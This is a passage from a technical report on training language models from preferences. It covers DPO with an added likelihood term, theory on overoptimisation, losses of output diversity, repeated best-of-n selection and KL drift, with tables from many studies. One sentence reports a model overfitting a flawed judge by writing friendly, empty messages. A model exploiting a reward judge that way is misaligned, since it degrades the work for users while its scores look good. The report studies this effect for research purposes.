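The frozen model's log-probabilities don't change during training, so the DPO loss, like the hinge loss, depends only on the gap between the trained model's log-probabilities for the two answers. When the log-probabilities of the beach-post summaries fall to −70 and −80, as in the earlier example, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.26. The KL penalty in the derivation covers every answer the model could give, but each training pair contains only two.

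*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers and a single comparison, in which a beats b. The last column, added for this report, shows the average true quality of each model's answers.

| | a | b | c | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Frozen model's probabilities | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
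| One solution that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solution with −log P(a) added | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model has a DPO loss of zero if it gives some probability to *a* and none to *b*, however it divides the probability between *a* and *c*. The model in the table meets this condition, but it gives the bad answer, *c*, half the time and is worse than the model before training. Adding −log P(*a*) to the loss means that this model no longer minimises it.

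Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected answer tends to dominate training because the slope of the loss with respect to P(y⁻) grows without limit as y⁻ becomes rare. This probably overstates the problem, because they treat the two probabilities as the variables, while a real model's gradient works through log-probabilities. In those terms, DPO pushes y⁺ up and y⁻ down with the same force, βσ(−m), and y⁺ falls only when the two answers' gradients overlap in the way described earlier. However, Cho and colleagues list seven papers from 2024 that report trouble raising the preferred answer's probability, including one by Razin and colleagues, who call the effect likelihood displacement.

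A fall isn't always harmful. If c had been the best answer in the example, moving probability from a to c would have improved the model. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO that lowered the log-probabilities of both answers and still performed better. Its developers added the likelihood term anyway, because they worried that rapid changes in the output distribution could make training unstable.

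### Who wrote the preferred answer

The combined loss usually takes the form

−log σ(m) − α log P(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|,

where |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the preferred answer. The upward push on log P(y⁺) becomes βσ(−m) + α/|y⁺|, while the downward push on log P(y⁻) stays at βσ(−m). As Liu and colleagues point out, changing β only rescales the step for a pair, whereas the new term changes its direction.

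The term's effect depends on who wrote y⁺. If the model wrote it, the term is a best-decode anchor or close to one. If other models wrote it, as in UltraFeedback, the term trains the model to imitate them. A person can also write y⁺. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, paired Shakespeare's lines with GPT-2's attempts to continue his sonnets, although they used DPO without the added term.

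### Correct answers sampled from the model

The best evidence for the term comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, now an old model, on about 7,500 GSM8K problems. For each problem they sampled 30 worked solutions, checked the final answers, and formed ten pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. After training on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, they repeated the process with the new model. They set β to 0.1 and α to 1, after trying four values of α between 0.25 and 2.

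All correct solutions count equally here, so the target is a correct solution but not necessarily the best one. On GSM8K, the target is sometimes human-written, because Pang and colleagues included the dataset's human-written solution among the correct ones so that there was always at least one. When all 30 of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the human solution was the preferred answer in all ten pairs for that problem. ARC-Challenge's science questions come without worked solutions, so every target there came from the model.

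The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Likelihood of preferred solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO only | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Likelihood first, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO and likelihood together | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Combining DPO with likelihood training clearly beats using either alone on GSM8K. The benefit is less certain on the other two benchmarks. Likelihood training alone produces most of the gain on MATH, and adding DPO raises the score by 0.9 points on 5,000 problems. DPO alone produces most of the gain on ARC-Challenge, and adding likelihood training raises the score by 2.0 points on 1,172 questions. Both increases are little more than one standard error. Further rounds of training raised the scores to 81.6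 on GSM8K, 86.7 on ARC-Challenge and 20.8 on MATH.

Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions before DPO did not replace the likelihood term. On GSM8K, DPO alone made those solutions less probable, especially after this fine-tuning, while DPO with the term made them more probable. Likelihood training alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones.

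*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the benefit differently: the preferred answer may be so unlike the model's own writing that DPO cannot teach the model to produce it. That doesn't fit this experiment, where the model wrote most of the preferred solutions. Pang and colleagues note that both answers in their pairs were already reasonably probable, and say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the answers come from other models.

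The same study partly compares human text with the model's own, using likelihood training without DPO. Fine-tuning on the human solutions gave 63.5% on GSM8K, against 65.2% for the preferred solutions. The 1.7-point gap is hard to interpret because each problem had one human solution but up to ten preferred ones. The log-probabilities are more informative, since fine-tuning on the human solutions hardly raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions. An anchor on human solutions would therefore probably do little to stop DPO from lowering those probabilities.

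### Answers written by other models

The gains are smaller when the answers come from other models. Liu and colleagues used DPO, with and without the term, to train one model on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture of public preference datasets. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. On 150 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the term 56% of the time for UltraFeedback and 54% for the mixture, with a standard error of about 4 points. Adding the term raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.2% to 23.3% for UltraFeedback and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the mixture.

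The term kept the preferred answers notably more probable than plain DPO did. However, plain DPO had already raised the first model's AlpacaEval win rate from 7.2% to 21.2% while those answers were becoming less probable, so the drop in probability cannot have done much harm there.

The 2026 HyPO paper, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, includes a similar test with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, using a weight of 0.03, which performed best in its sweep.

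| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The last column shows the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Adding the likelihood term barely changed this share and did not change the raw win rate. The 1.8-point gain in the length-controlled win rate could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of five weights for the term on the same benchmark.

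HyPO corrects a different fault in DPO. When the frozen model ranks a pair wrongly, m becomes positive before the trained model ranks it correctly. Suppose β is 1, and the preferred answer's log-probability is 3 nats below the rejected one's in the frozen model and 1 nat below it in the trained model. Then m is 2 and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12, although the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. HyPO treats the frozen model's gap as zero whenever that model favours the rejected answer, which keeps the pair's weight high until the trained model ranks it correctly.

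### The adversarial-regulariser theorem

Liu and colleagues also derive the likelihood term from a more general principle. A reward function learned from a limited set of comparisons is least reliable on answers unlike those in the data, and a model trained to maximise it can drift towards exactly those answers. Their remedy is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable reward function. Formally, the model maximises, and the reward function minimises,

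η × average of [ r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) − β KL(P ‖ P_frozen) ] + loss of r on the comparisons.

Here y comes from the model, y_base comes from a fixed baseline distribution, and η sets the weight of the first part. The second part keeps r consistent with the human choices. Within that limit, the least favourable r gives the model's answers low scores relative to the baseline's. It can give unfamiliar answers low scores without fitting the human choices any worse, so a model that relies on such answers does badly.

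Nobody could easily train a language model on this objective as it stands. Under some conditions, though, the order of maximising and minimising doesn't matter, and one can solve for the model first. That is the same problem as in the derivation of DPO, and its best value is β log Z(x). What remains of the bracket is β log Z(x) − r(x, y_base), which the formula for r turns into −β log P(y_base | x) plus a constant. The comparison loss becomes the DPO loss, and the whole objective reduces to

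DPO loss − ηβ log P(y_base | x).

The theorem guarantees that the trained model's average true reward falls short of a chosen competitor's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. It assumes that human choices follow the logistic formula used to train reward models, and that the true reward function is bounded and belongs to the class of functions considered. That class must also be regular enough to allow the maximum and minimum to be swapped. The comparisons must adequately cover the competitor's answers relative to the baseline's, and training must find the exact optimum, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. The theorem also requires both η and β to shrink as 1/√N, so the anchor must weaken as the number of comparisons grows.

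The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With 60,000 comparisons and the coverage and complexity factors both set to 1, the main part of the bound is about 0.07 for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 5, it is about 110, even though the gap can never exceed 5. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the term might help than for predicting how much.

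The theorem also allows different anchor texts. Liu and colleagues mention both the preferred answers and the initial model's outputs as possible baselines, and used the preferred answers in their experiments. The main requirement is that the comparisons cover the anchor text. SLiC-HF's best decodes would probably meet it, since each one appears in the ranked pairs. A human reference might not, because the data do little to limit r's error on it unless the pairs contain it or similar text. This is a theoretical argument for best decodes, though the theorem covers the DPO loss and not SLiC-HF's hinge loss.

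### How strong the added term really is

Cho and colleagues accept that the likelihood term can stop the fall, but argue that a weight large enough to do so dominates training and pulls the model away from the frozen one. DPO's push on y⁺ shrinks as m grows, while the likelihood's push stays constant. They plot the loss for a pair with frozen probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss behaves like plain DPO at weights of 0.01 and 0.1, has the intended shape at 1, and draws the model far from its starting point at 10. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, which they call common settings, the likelihood's push on y⁺ is at least ten times DPO's.

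Pang and colleagues used those same settings but divided the log-likelihood by the answer's length, which the formula in *Rethinking DPO* does not do. For a 200-token answer, this division makes the log-likelihood term 200 times smaller. The last column of this table shows the ratio of the anchor's push on y⁺ to the ranking loss's push at the start of training, assuming 200-token answers.

| | Weight | Log-likelihood | β | Relative push |
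|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF anchored on y⁺, if λ was 1 | 1 | Whole answer | – | 1 |
| Cho and colleagues, illustration | 1 | Whole answer | 0.1 | 20 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | Average per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | 0.03 | Probably average per token | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.005 × β | Whole answer | Any | 0.01 |

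A weight of 1 can thus vary greatly in strength between experiments, while the weights of 1 and 0.03 in the two experiments with per-token averages differ in strength by only a factor of about three. The figure for Liu and colleagues is uncertain because their list of training settings gives η as 0.01 and 0.05 instead of 0.005. Those may be β values mislabelled as η, since the list has no entry for β and the published recipe they followed uses a β of 0.01.

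The likelihood term still comes to dominate, but later in training. With Pang and colleagues' settings and a 200-token answer, its gradient on y⁺ exceeds DPO's once m reaches about 3.

The likelihood term pulls the model towards the distribution of preferred answers, so how far the model moves depends on who wrote y⁺. If the preferred answers are the model's own correct solutions to a problem it solves half the time, the term's optimum at most doubles the probability of any solution. If another model wrote them, the optimum imitates that model and could be much further from the starting model. The objection is therefore strongest for datasets like UltraFeedback and weakest for best decodes.

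Cho and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no anchor text. In the DPO loss, they replace P(y⁻) with the mixture s × P(y⁻) + (1 − s) × P_frozen(y⁻), where s is between 0 and 1. The mixture can't drop below (1 − s) times the frozen model's value, so lowering P(y⁻) alone can reduce the loss only so much. They prove that, for a single pair, if the loss never rises, P(y⁺) never drops below (1 − s) times its original value, so with s = 0.5 the preferred answer can lose at most half its probability.

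### Whether the frozen model is still needed

If a likelihood term can keep the trained model from drifting, the frozen model may be unnecessary. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how much the frozen model contributes. They first varied β while training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback without a likelihood term. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and "ranked" is the percentage of held-out pairs that the trained model ordered correctly.

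| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranked | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | Degenerate | 68.0 |

Lowering β, which loosens the tie to the frozen model, helped up to a point. Beyond that point, the models kept improving at ranking answers but got worse at writing them, much as BRIO's model did without its anchor. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but unevenly. A small share of tokens changed a great deal, and that share grew as β fell.

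They then removed the frozen model from the DPO formula, which worked no better than DPO with the best β. At that β, DPO also outperformed ORPO, which relies on the likelihood of the preferred answer instead of a frozen model. ORPO's developers had reported that ORPO outperformed DPO. Using a stronger frozen model could improve DPO's results further, but only if it was similar to the model being trained.

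On this evidence, anchoring on the likelihood of the preferred answer doesn't fully replace a well-tuned tie to the frozen model. But UltraFeedback's answers came from other models, so it remains unclear whether anchoring on the model's own best outputs could.

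## Effects on the diversity of outputs

A model can lack variety in two ways. It may write nearly the same summary every time it receives the same post, or its summaries of different posts may all sound alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measure the two separately. For per-input diversity, they draw 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, score how varied each set of 16 is, and average the scores. For across-input diversity, they take one output per input and score all 500 as a single set.

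### What each measure misses

The entropy of a model's outputs is zero if the model always writes the same text and log k if it is equally likely to write each of k texts. This measure treats every paraphrase as a new output, so "any tips for a first date at the beach?" and "any tips for a first beach date?" count as being as different as two unrelated summaries. Some researchers instead measure the entropy of the next token, which can be high at every step even if the outputs all mean the same thing. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes token-level from output-level diversity and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

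Distinct n-grams are the different runs of n words in a set of outputs. Kirk and colleagues adjust the count so that it doesn't favour short outputs. The count ignores meaning, so both gibberish and rewordings of the same idea raise it.

Embedding distance handles paraphrase better. A second model turns each text into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. But the vectors for "she will enjoy the ride" and "she won't enjoy the ride" may be close together. A classifier that detects contradictions between outputs can separate them, but it also gives a high score to a model that is merely inconsistent.

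Another way to measure diversity is to count distinct ideas. The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For 16 outputs, it ranges from 1 (all the same) to 16 (nothing in common). If the outputs fall into known types, it is simpler to sum the squared probabilities of the types. This sum is the probability that two independent outputs are of the same type, and its reciprocal is an effective number of types. Both counts depend on first deciding which texts express the same idea.

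Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories written by the Olmo 3 base model and by a version trained to reason. The distinct n-gram score was 0.23 for the base model and 0.80 for the trained model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model uses varied wording for similar content. The base model's low n-gram score may also reflect repetition within its stories, which is common in models without fine-tuning.

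### Selection with three types of answer

Suppose a prompt has three types of answer, A, B and C, from best to worst. People give them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the supervised model has learned these proportions. A judge that always ranks correctly picks the best of eight outputs sampled from the model. It picks A if at least one of the eight is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.832. It picks B with probability 0.164, and it picks C only if all eight are C, which has probability 0.5⁸, or 0.004.

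If training matches its target exactly, training on the winners gives the model these new probabilities, and the second round draws its eight outputs from the new model. Alternatively, a developer can make every round's target an equal mix of the original human distribution and the winners.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Effective types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.03 | 2.63 |
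| Winners only, one round | 0.832 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Winners only, two rounds | >0.999 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Half human, after it settles | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 2.25 |

After two rounds of training on winners alone, the model gives an answer other than A less than once in a million attempts. When half the target is human-written, the mix of answers is close to its final value by the second round. C stays at 0.25 because the human half supplies half of C's original 0.5 and the winners supply almost none.

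Most of the entropy that the human data preserves comes from C, the worst answer. B, a reasonable answer, is slightly less likely in the settled mix than after one round of training on winners alone. The human half of the mix preserves each type of answer in proportion to how often people use it, regardless of quality.

SLiC-HF draws its decodes once, so its best-decode anchor corresponds to the one-round row. The later rows describe methods that refresh their samples. They also leave out the ranking loss, which also lowers the probabilities of B and C.

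### What theory says about repeated selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove more general results for a less strict form of selection. At each round, the model produces K outputs, a person or a judge keeps one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model trains on the kept outputs. Their main results also assume that training fits its target exactly.

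When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, one round changes their probabilities to 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, and a second changes them to 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t such rounds give the same model as reward maximisation with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t, so each additional round is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

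The process still eventually collapses onto the highest-reward outputs. The convergence theorem assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the starting model gives some probability to outputs at that limit. The model then converges to producing only those outputs, in their original proportions. If A and B tied for the highest reward and the starting model produced them in a 2:3 ratio, the final model would produce A 40% of the time and B 60%. A learned reward model gives almost every text a slightly different score, so exact ties are rare and little variety would survive.

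Including human data in each round changes the long-run result of repeated training. Let f be the share of selected outputs in each round's target; the rest comes from the original distribution. (Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the ratio of selected to original data. This λ is not the anchor weight.) They prove that the average of exp(reward) stays above its starting value as long as the original outputs differ in reward. They also prove a bound on how far the model moves, but only if f is less than 1/K.

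The reason for the condition is easy to see. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If M is the largest factor by which any output has grown so far, then after the next round

new M ≤ (1 − f) + f K M.

When fK is below 1, no output can ever become more than (1 − f)/(1 − fK) times as probable as it was at the start. With K = 8 and a tenth of the target selected (f = 0.1), that limit is 4.5. With half selected, fK is 4 and the formula gives no limit.

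The half-human mix in the table does not meet the condition, but it still settles smoothly because A was already common. The danger is a very rare output that the judge strongly prefers. If A had started at one in a million and the judge always preferred it, A would roughly quadruple each round and make up nearly half of all outputs after about 11 rounds. This is one way a fault in the judge could come to dominate the outputs, as happened when RRHF refreshed its samples often and the model began to write friendly, empty messages.

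The other types of answer are partly protected because each round's target includes the human distribution with weight 1 − f, so every type keeps at least that fraction of its original probability. With f at one half, the judge can reduce the probability of B or C by at most half. An anchor that uses only the model's best outputs doesn't guarantee this minimum.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing mostly aeroplanes. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real images made up two thirds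 of the training target, the classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off. That mix does not meet the theorem's condition for any K of three or more, so the condition is stricter than this case required.

Real data helps less when the selection is adversarial. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with some selections chosen to mislead the model. Adding real images moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack. A preference judge's errors are rarely deliberate, so this experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary training.

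### Human references must be varied themselves

The half-human row assumes that the references contain all three types in their natural proportions. If every reference were type B, a supervised model that matched them exactly would write only B. The best of its eight decodes would also be B, so neither anchor could preserve the other two types.

The number of references matters too. Suppose a model copies the proportions in n answers drawn at random from the human population. On average, the chance that two of its answers match is

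0.38 + 0.62/n,

where 0.38 is the chance for two people. With 100 answers it is 0.39, with ten it is 0.44, and with one it is 1. The Reddit data has exactly one TL;DR per post. A model that memorised it would have no variety on that post, however different the authors of the dataset are from one another. Human references can preserve per-input variety only because the model generalises from similar posts, which stops once it fits each post's reference exactly.

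Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested supervised training on questions that many people had answered. They used three large opinion surveys and four small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to pick one of the survey's answers. For each group, the researchers divided the chance that two of the model's answers matched by the chance that two real respondents' answers matched. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

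Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level of 1 on every survey. The smaller Qwen model started closest to the human level, but fine-tuning on a small dataset raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data brought it back down.

A test on programming problems gave a similar result for longer outputs. Before training, the models' median ratios of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Training on human solutions moved all the ratios towards 1. Human data can therefore also reduce variety when a model starts out more varied than people.

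Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most

√KL(human answers ‖ model).

Training with cross-entropy on human references reduces this same divergence, so the result gives a formal reason to expect a human-reference anchor to protect variety. The guarantee is useful for survey answers, where a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1, but it is of little use for summaries. An excess of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 1.5 nats over 30 tokens, and the resulting limit of 1.22 is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

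The experiments show that a model can learn to produce varied outputs from varied human text. Because they included no preference training, they do not show that anchoring to human references would preserve this variety while a ranking loss pushed the model toward less varied outputs.

### What happens after preference training

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from preferences on the Reddit summaries, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Both models started from the same pre-trained weights, and the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Reinforcement learning substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for the same input. It also reduced diversity across different inputs, but less, and only on some measures. The KL penalty evidently didn't prevent the loss of diversity, though the experiment didn't test anchoring to a target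 text.

According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following. The training data may explain this. Many Reddit users wrote the summaries, but a single OpenAI model wrote all the answers used for supervised fine-tuning on instructions, so the supervised model's outputs may already have had little variety for further training to reduce.

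Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
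|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think model's supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked examples from just two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on material from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety. DPO then reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues infer that preference training removes whatever variety remains after the supervised stage. However, the two versions also differ in their preference data and in whether they reason before answering, which could also explain the result.

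The largest loss of diversity in either line came from supervised fine-tuning on text from two models, which weakens any simple claim that only preference training reduces diversity. Anchoring to such model-written text would pull the model towards the same narrow distribution. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. However, they were far less accurate, scoring 50–61% on GSM8K against 93% for Think.

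### Changing the weight of the likelihood term

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, come closest to testing how an anchor affects diversity. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they added the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with four weights at each of three values of β.

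Models that gave the preferred answers a higher probability generally wrote less varied text across inputs, as measured by distinct n-grams. The same trend held when the added term raised that probability, which suggests that a stronger anchor on preferred answers tends to reduce diversity. The term hardly changed performance when it hardly changed the probability.

They also trained with the SLiC hinge loss and six weights for a different anchor,

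log( 1 + exp( 1 − log[ P(y⁺)/P_frozen(y⁺) ] ) ).

This term raises the probability of the preferred answer, but its effect weakens as that answer becomes more probable than it was under the frozen model. Among the hinge-loss models too, those that gave preferred answers a lower probability tended to produce more varied outputs.

More variety was useful only up to a point. The models that a separate reward model rated best gave the preferred answers a moderate probability. A curve fitted the relation between that probability and the win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models that gave the preferred answers higher probabilities recalled facts better on two question-answering tests.

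Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring the ten most probable next tokens to detect when greater variety is only noise. With DPO, the entropy over these ten rose early in training and later fell, often at about the point where the win rate began to drop. Distinct n-grams kept rising because the model was now adding irrelevant or nonsensical words. With the hinge loss, the entropy continued to rise, but the ten tokens' total probability shrank, so words outside the ten became more likely.

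The preferred answers in UltraFeedback, the public dataset in these tests, were machine-written, not human references or the trained model's own best outputs. Raising their probability pulls the model towards that one set of answers, so the effect could differ with a varied collection of human text. The study also used next-token entropy as a proxy for per-input diversity instead of measuring it by repeated sampling.

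### How much of the lost variety was worth having

Some of the variety in a supervised model's outputs comes from mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure diversity only among outputs that reach a quality threshold. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as finding that preference-tuned models are more diverse by this measure.

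The three-type example shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B are acceptable and C is not. The table gives the average number of different acceptable types after 2, 8 and 16 draws.

| | 2 draws | 8 draws | 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.87 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| Winners only, one round | 1.27 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Winners only, two rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One round of selection lowers the entropy by more than half, but a user who asks twice sees more variety among acceptable outputs than before. This advantage disappears by eight draws. A second round removes B, and no realistic number of draws will bring it back. The reply therefore supports one round of best-decode training well, at least with an accurate judge, but it is a poor defence of repeated rounds.

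Karouzos and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on tasks with checkable answers by comparing diversity among all outputs with diversity among the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 38% on MBPP, another programming set, and 57–64% on mathematics. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it was 83%. Incorrect answers account for the rest of the loss on each task.

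Losing variety among correct answers may not matter much. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%. The same procedure added only 0.4 points to the Think model's accuracy, which was already 93%. The loss is harder to justify in creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. However, a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so training may help readers who want one story but hurt those who want several.

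Diversity can also fall on problems the model has not yet solved, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found when it studied reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The paper attributes this to habits learned on solved questions carrying over to unsolved ones. As training continued, the model eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples, a loss that removing bad answers can't explain.

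A preference judge may also give good answers lower scores for being unusual. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that human labellers favour text to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. A judge trained on the labellers' choices would tend to select conventional outputs as targets. Human references avoid this filter but keep the errors it would have removed.

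Other methods try to keep several good answers by changing the preferences. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that record similarly good answers as ties, and another method, DivPO, that favours varied preferred answers. A best-decode anchor could similarly use several highly ranked decodes of different kinds as targets for the same post. In the three-type example, it would keep a B whenever the eight decodes include one, instead of discarding it when an A is present.

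## Effects on drift from the supervised model

Choosing the best of several decodes makes a model's outputs less varied and moves them away from the supervised model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues did not measure this drift for SLiC-HF, so the evidence comes from calculation and from experiments with related training methods.

### Four measures of drift

Developers usually estimate the reverse KL from the trained model's own outputs. In the procedure Lambert gives, they sample a text from the trained model, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtract the supervised model's total from the trained model's. A summary with a log-probability of −30 under the trained model and −36 under the supervised model gives 6 nats. A single text can give a negative number, so developers average over many texts. The estimate also grows with the length of the texts. At 0.1 nats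 per token, a 30-token summary adds 3 nats and a 50-token summary adds 5, so a model that writes longer summaries gets a higher KL even if the KL per token stays the same.

The loss on held-out human references measures how much probability the trained model gives to text that people wrote. If the supervised model matched human writing exactly, the references would be equivalent to samples from it, and the rise in this loss during preference training would equal the forward KL. No supervised model matches human writing exactly, so the loss can also fall as the model drifts, if training brings it closer to human writing.

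Average length is the easiest check for drift, and it showed that SLiC-HF's summaries had grown longer, but two models can write equally long summaries that have little else in common. Scores on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic for a model trained on summaries, show how much drift has harmed the model's other abilities, but they don't detect harmless changes such as a new tone.

### How far selection moves the target

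For a best-decode anchor, one can calculate how far the target lies from the distribution that supplied the samples. Let u be an output's position in the judge's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the output's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, as in the best-of-n formula of Gui and colleagues, and a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The reverse KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n for winners,

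KL(best-of-n ‖ sampled) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64.

The forward KL averages minus the same logarithm over ordinary samples, for which ln u averages −1:

KL(sampled ‖ best-of-n) = n − 1 − ln n.

The forward KL is 4.92 nats for n = 8 and 58.84 for n = 64, a twelvefold increase, while the reverse KL increases less than threefold. A model that matched the best-of-64 distribution would therefore still be fairly close to the supervised model when measured on its own outputs, but it would assign very low probability to many of the supervised model's outputs.

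Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the reverse-KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

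The derivation above goes wrong here because it assumes each output takes up a tiny part of the ranking. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no summary has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 8 is at most about 0.0001 nats, so the formula is safe for summaries of ordinary length, but it can be far off for one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate that uses the probability of the selected output. In the two-output example with n = 8, it matches the true value of 0.67 to two decimals.

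They also prove that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, according to the judge that picked it. This limit is 89% for eight samples and 98% for 64, so going from eight to 64 adds 2 nats of reverse KL and raises the limit by about 10 percentage points.

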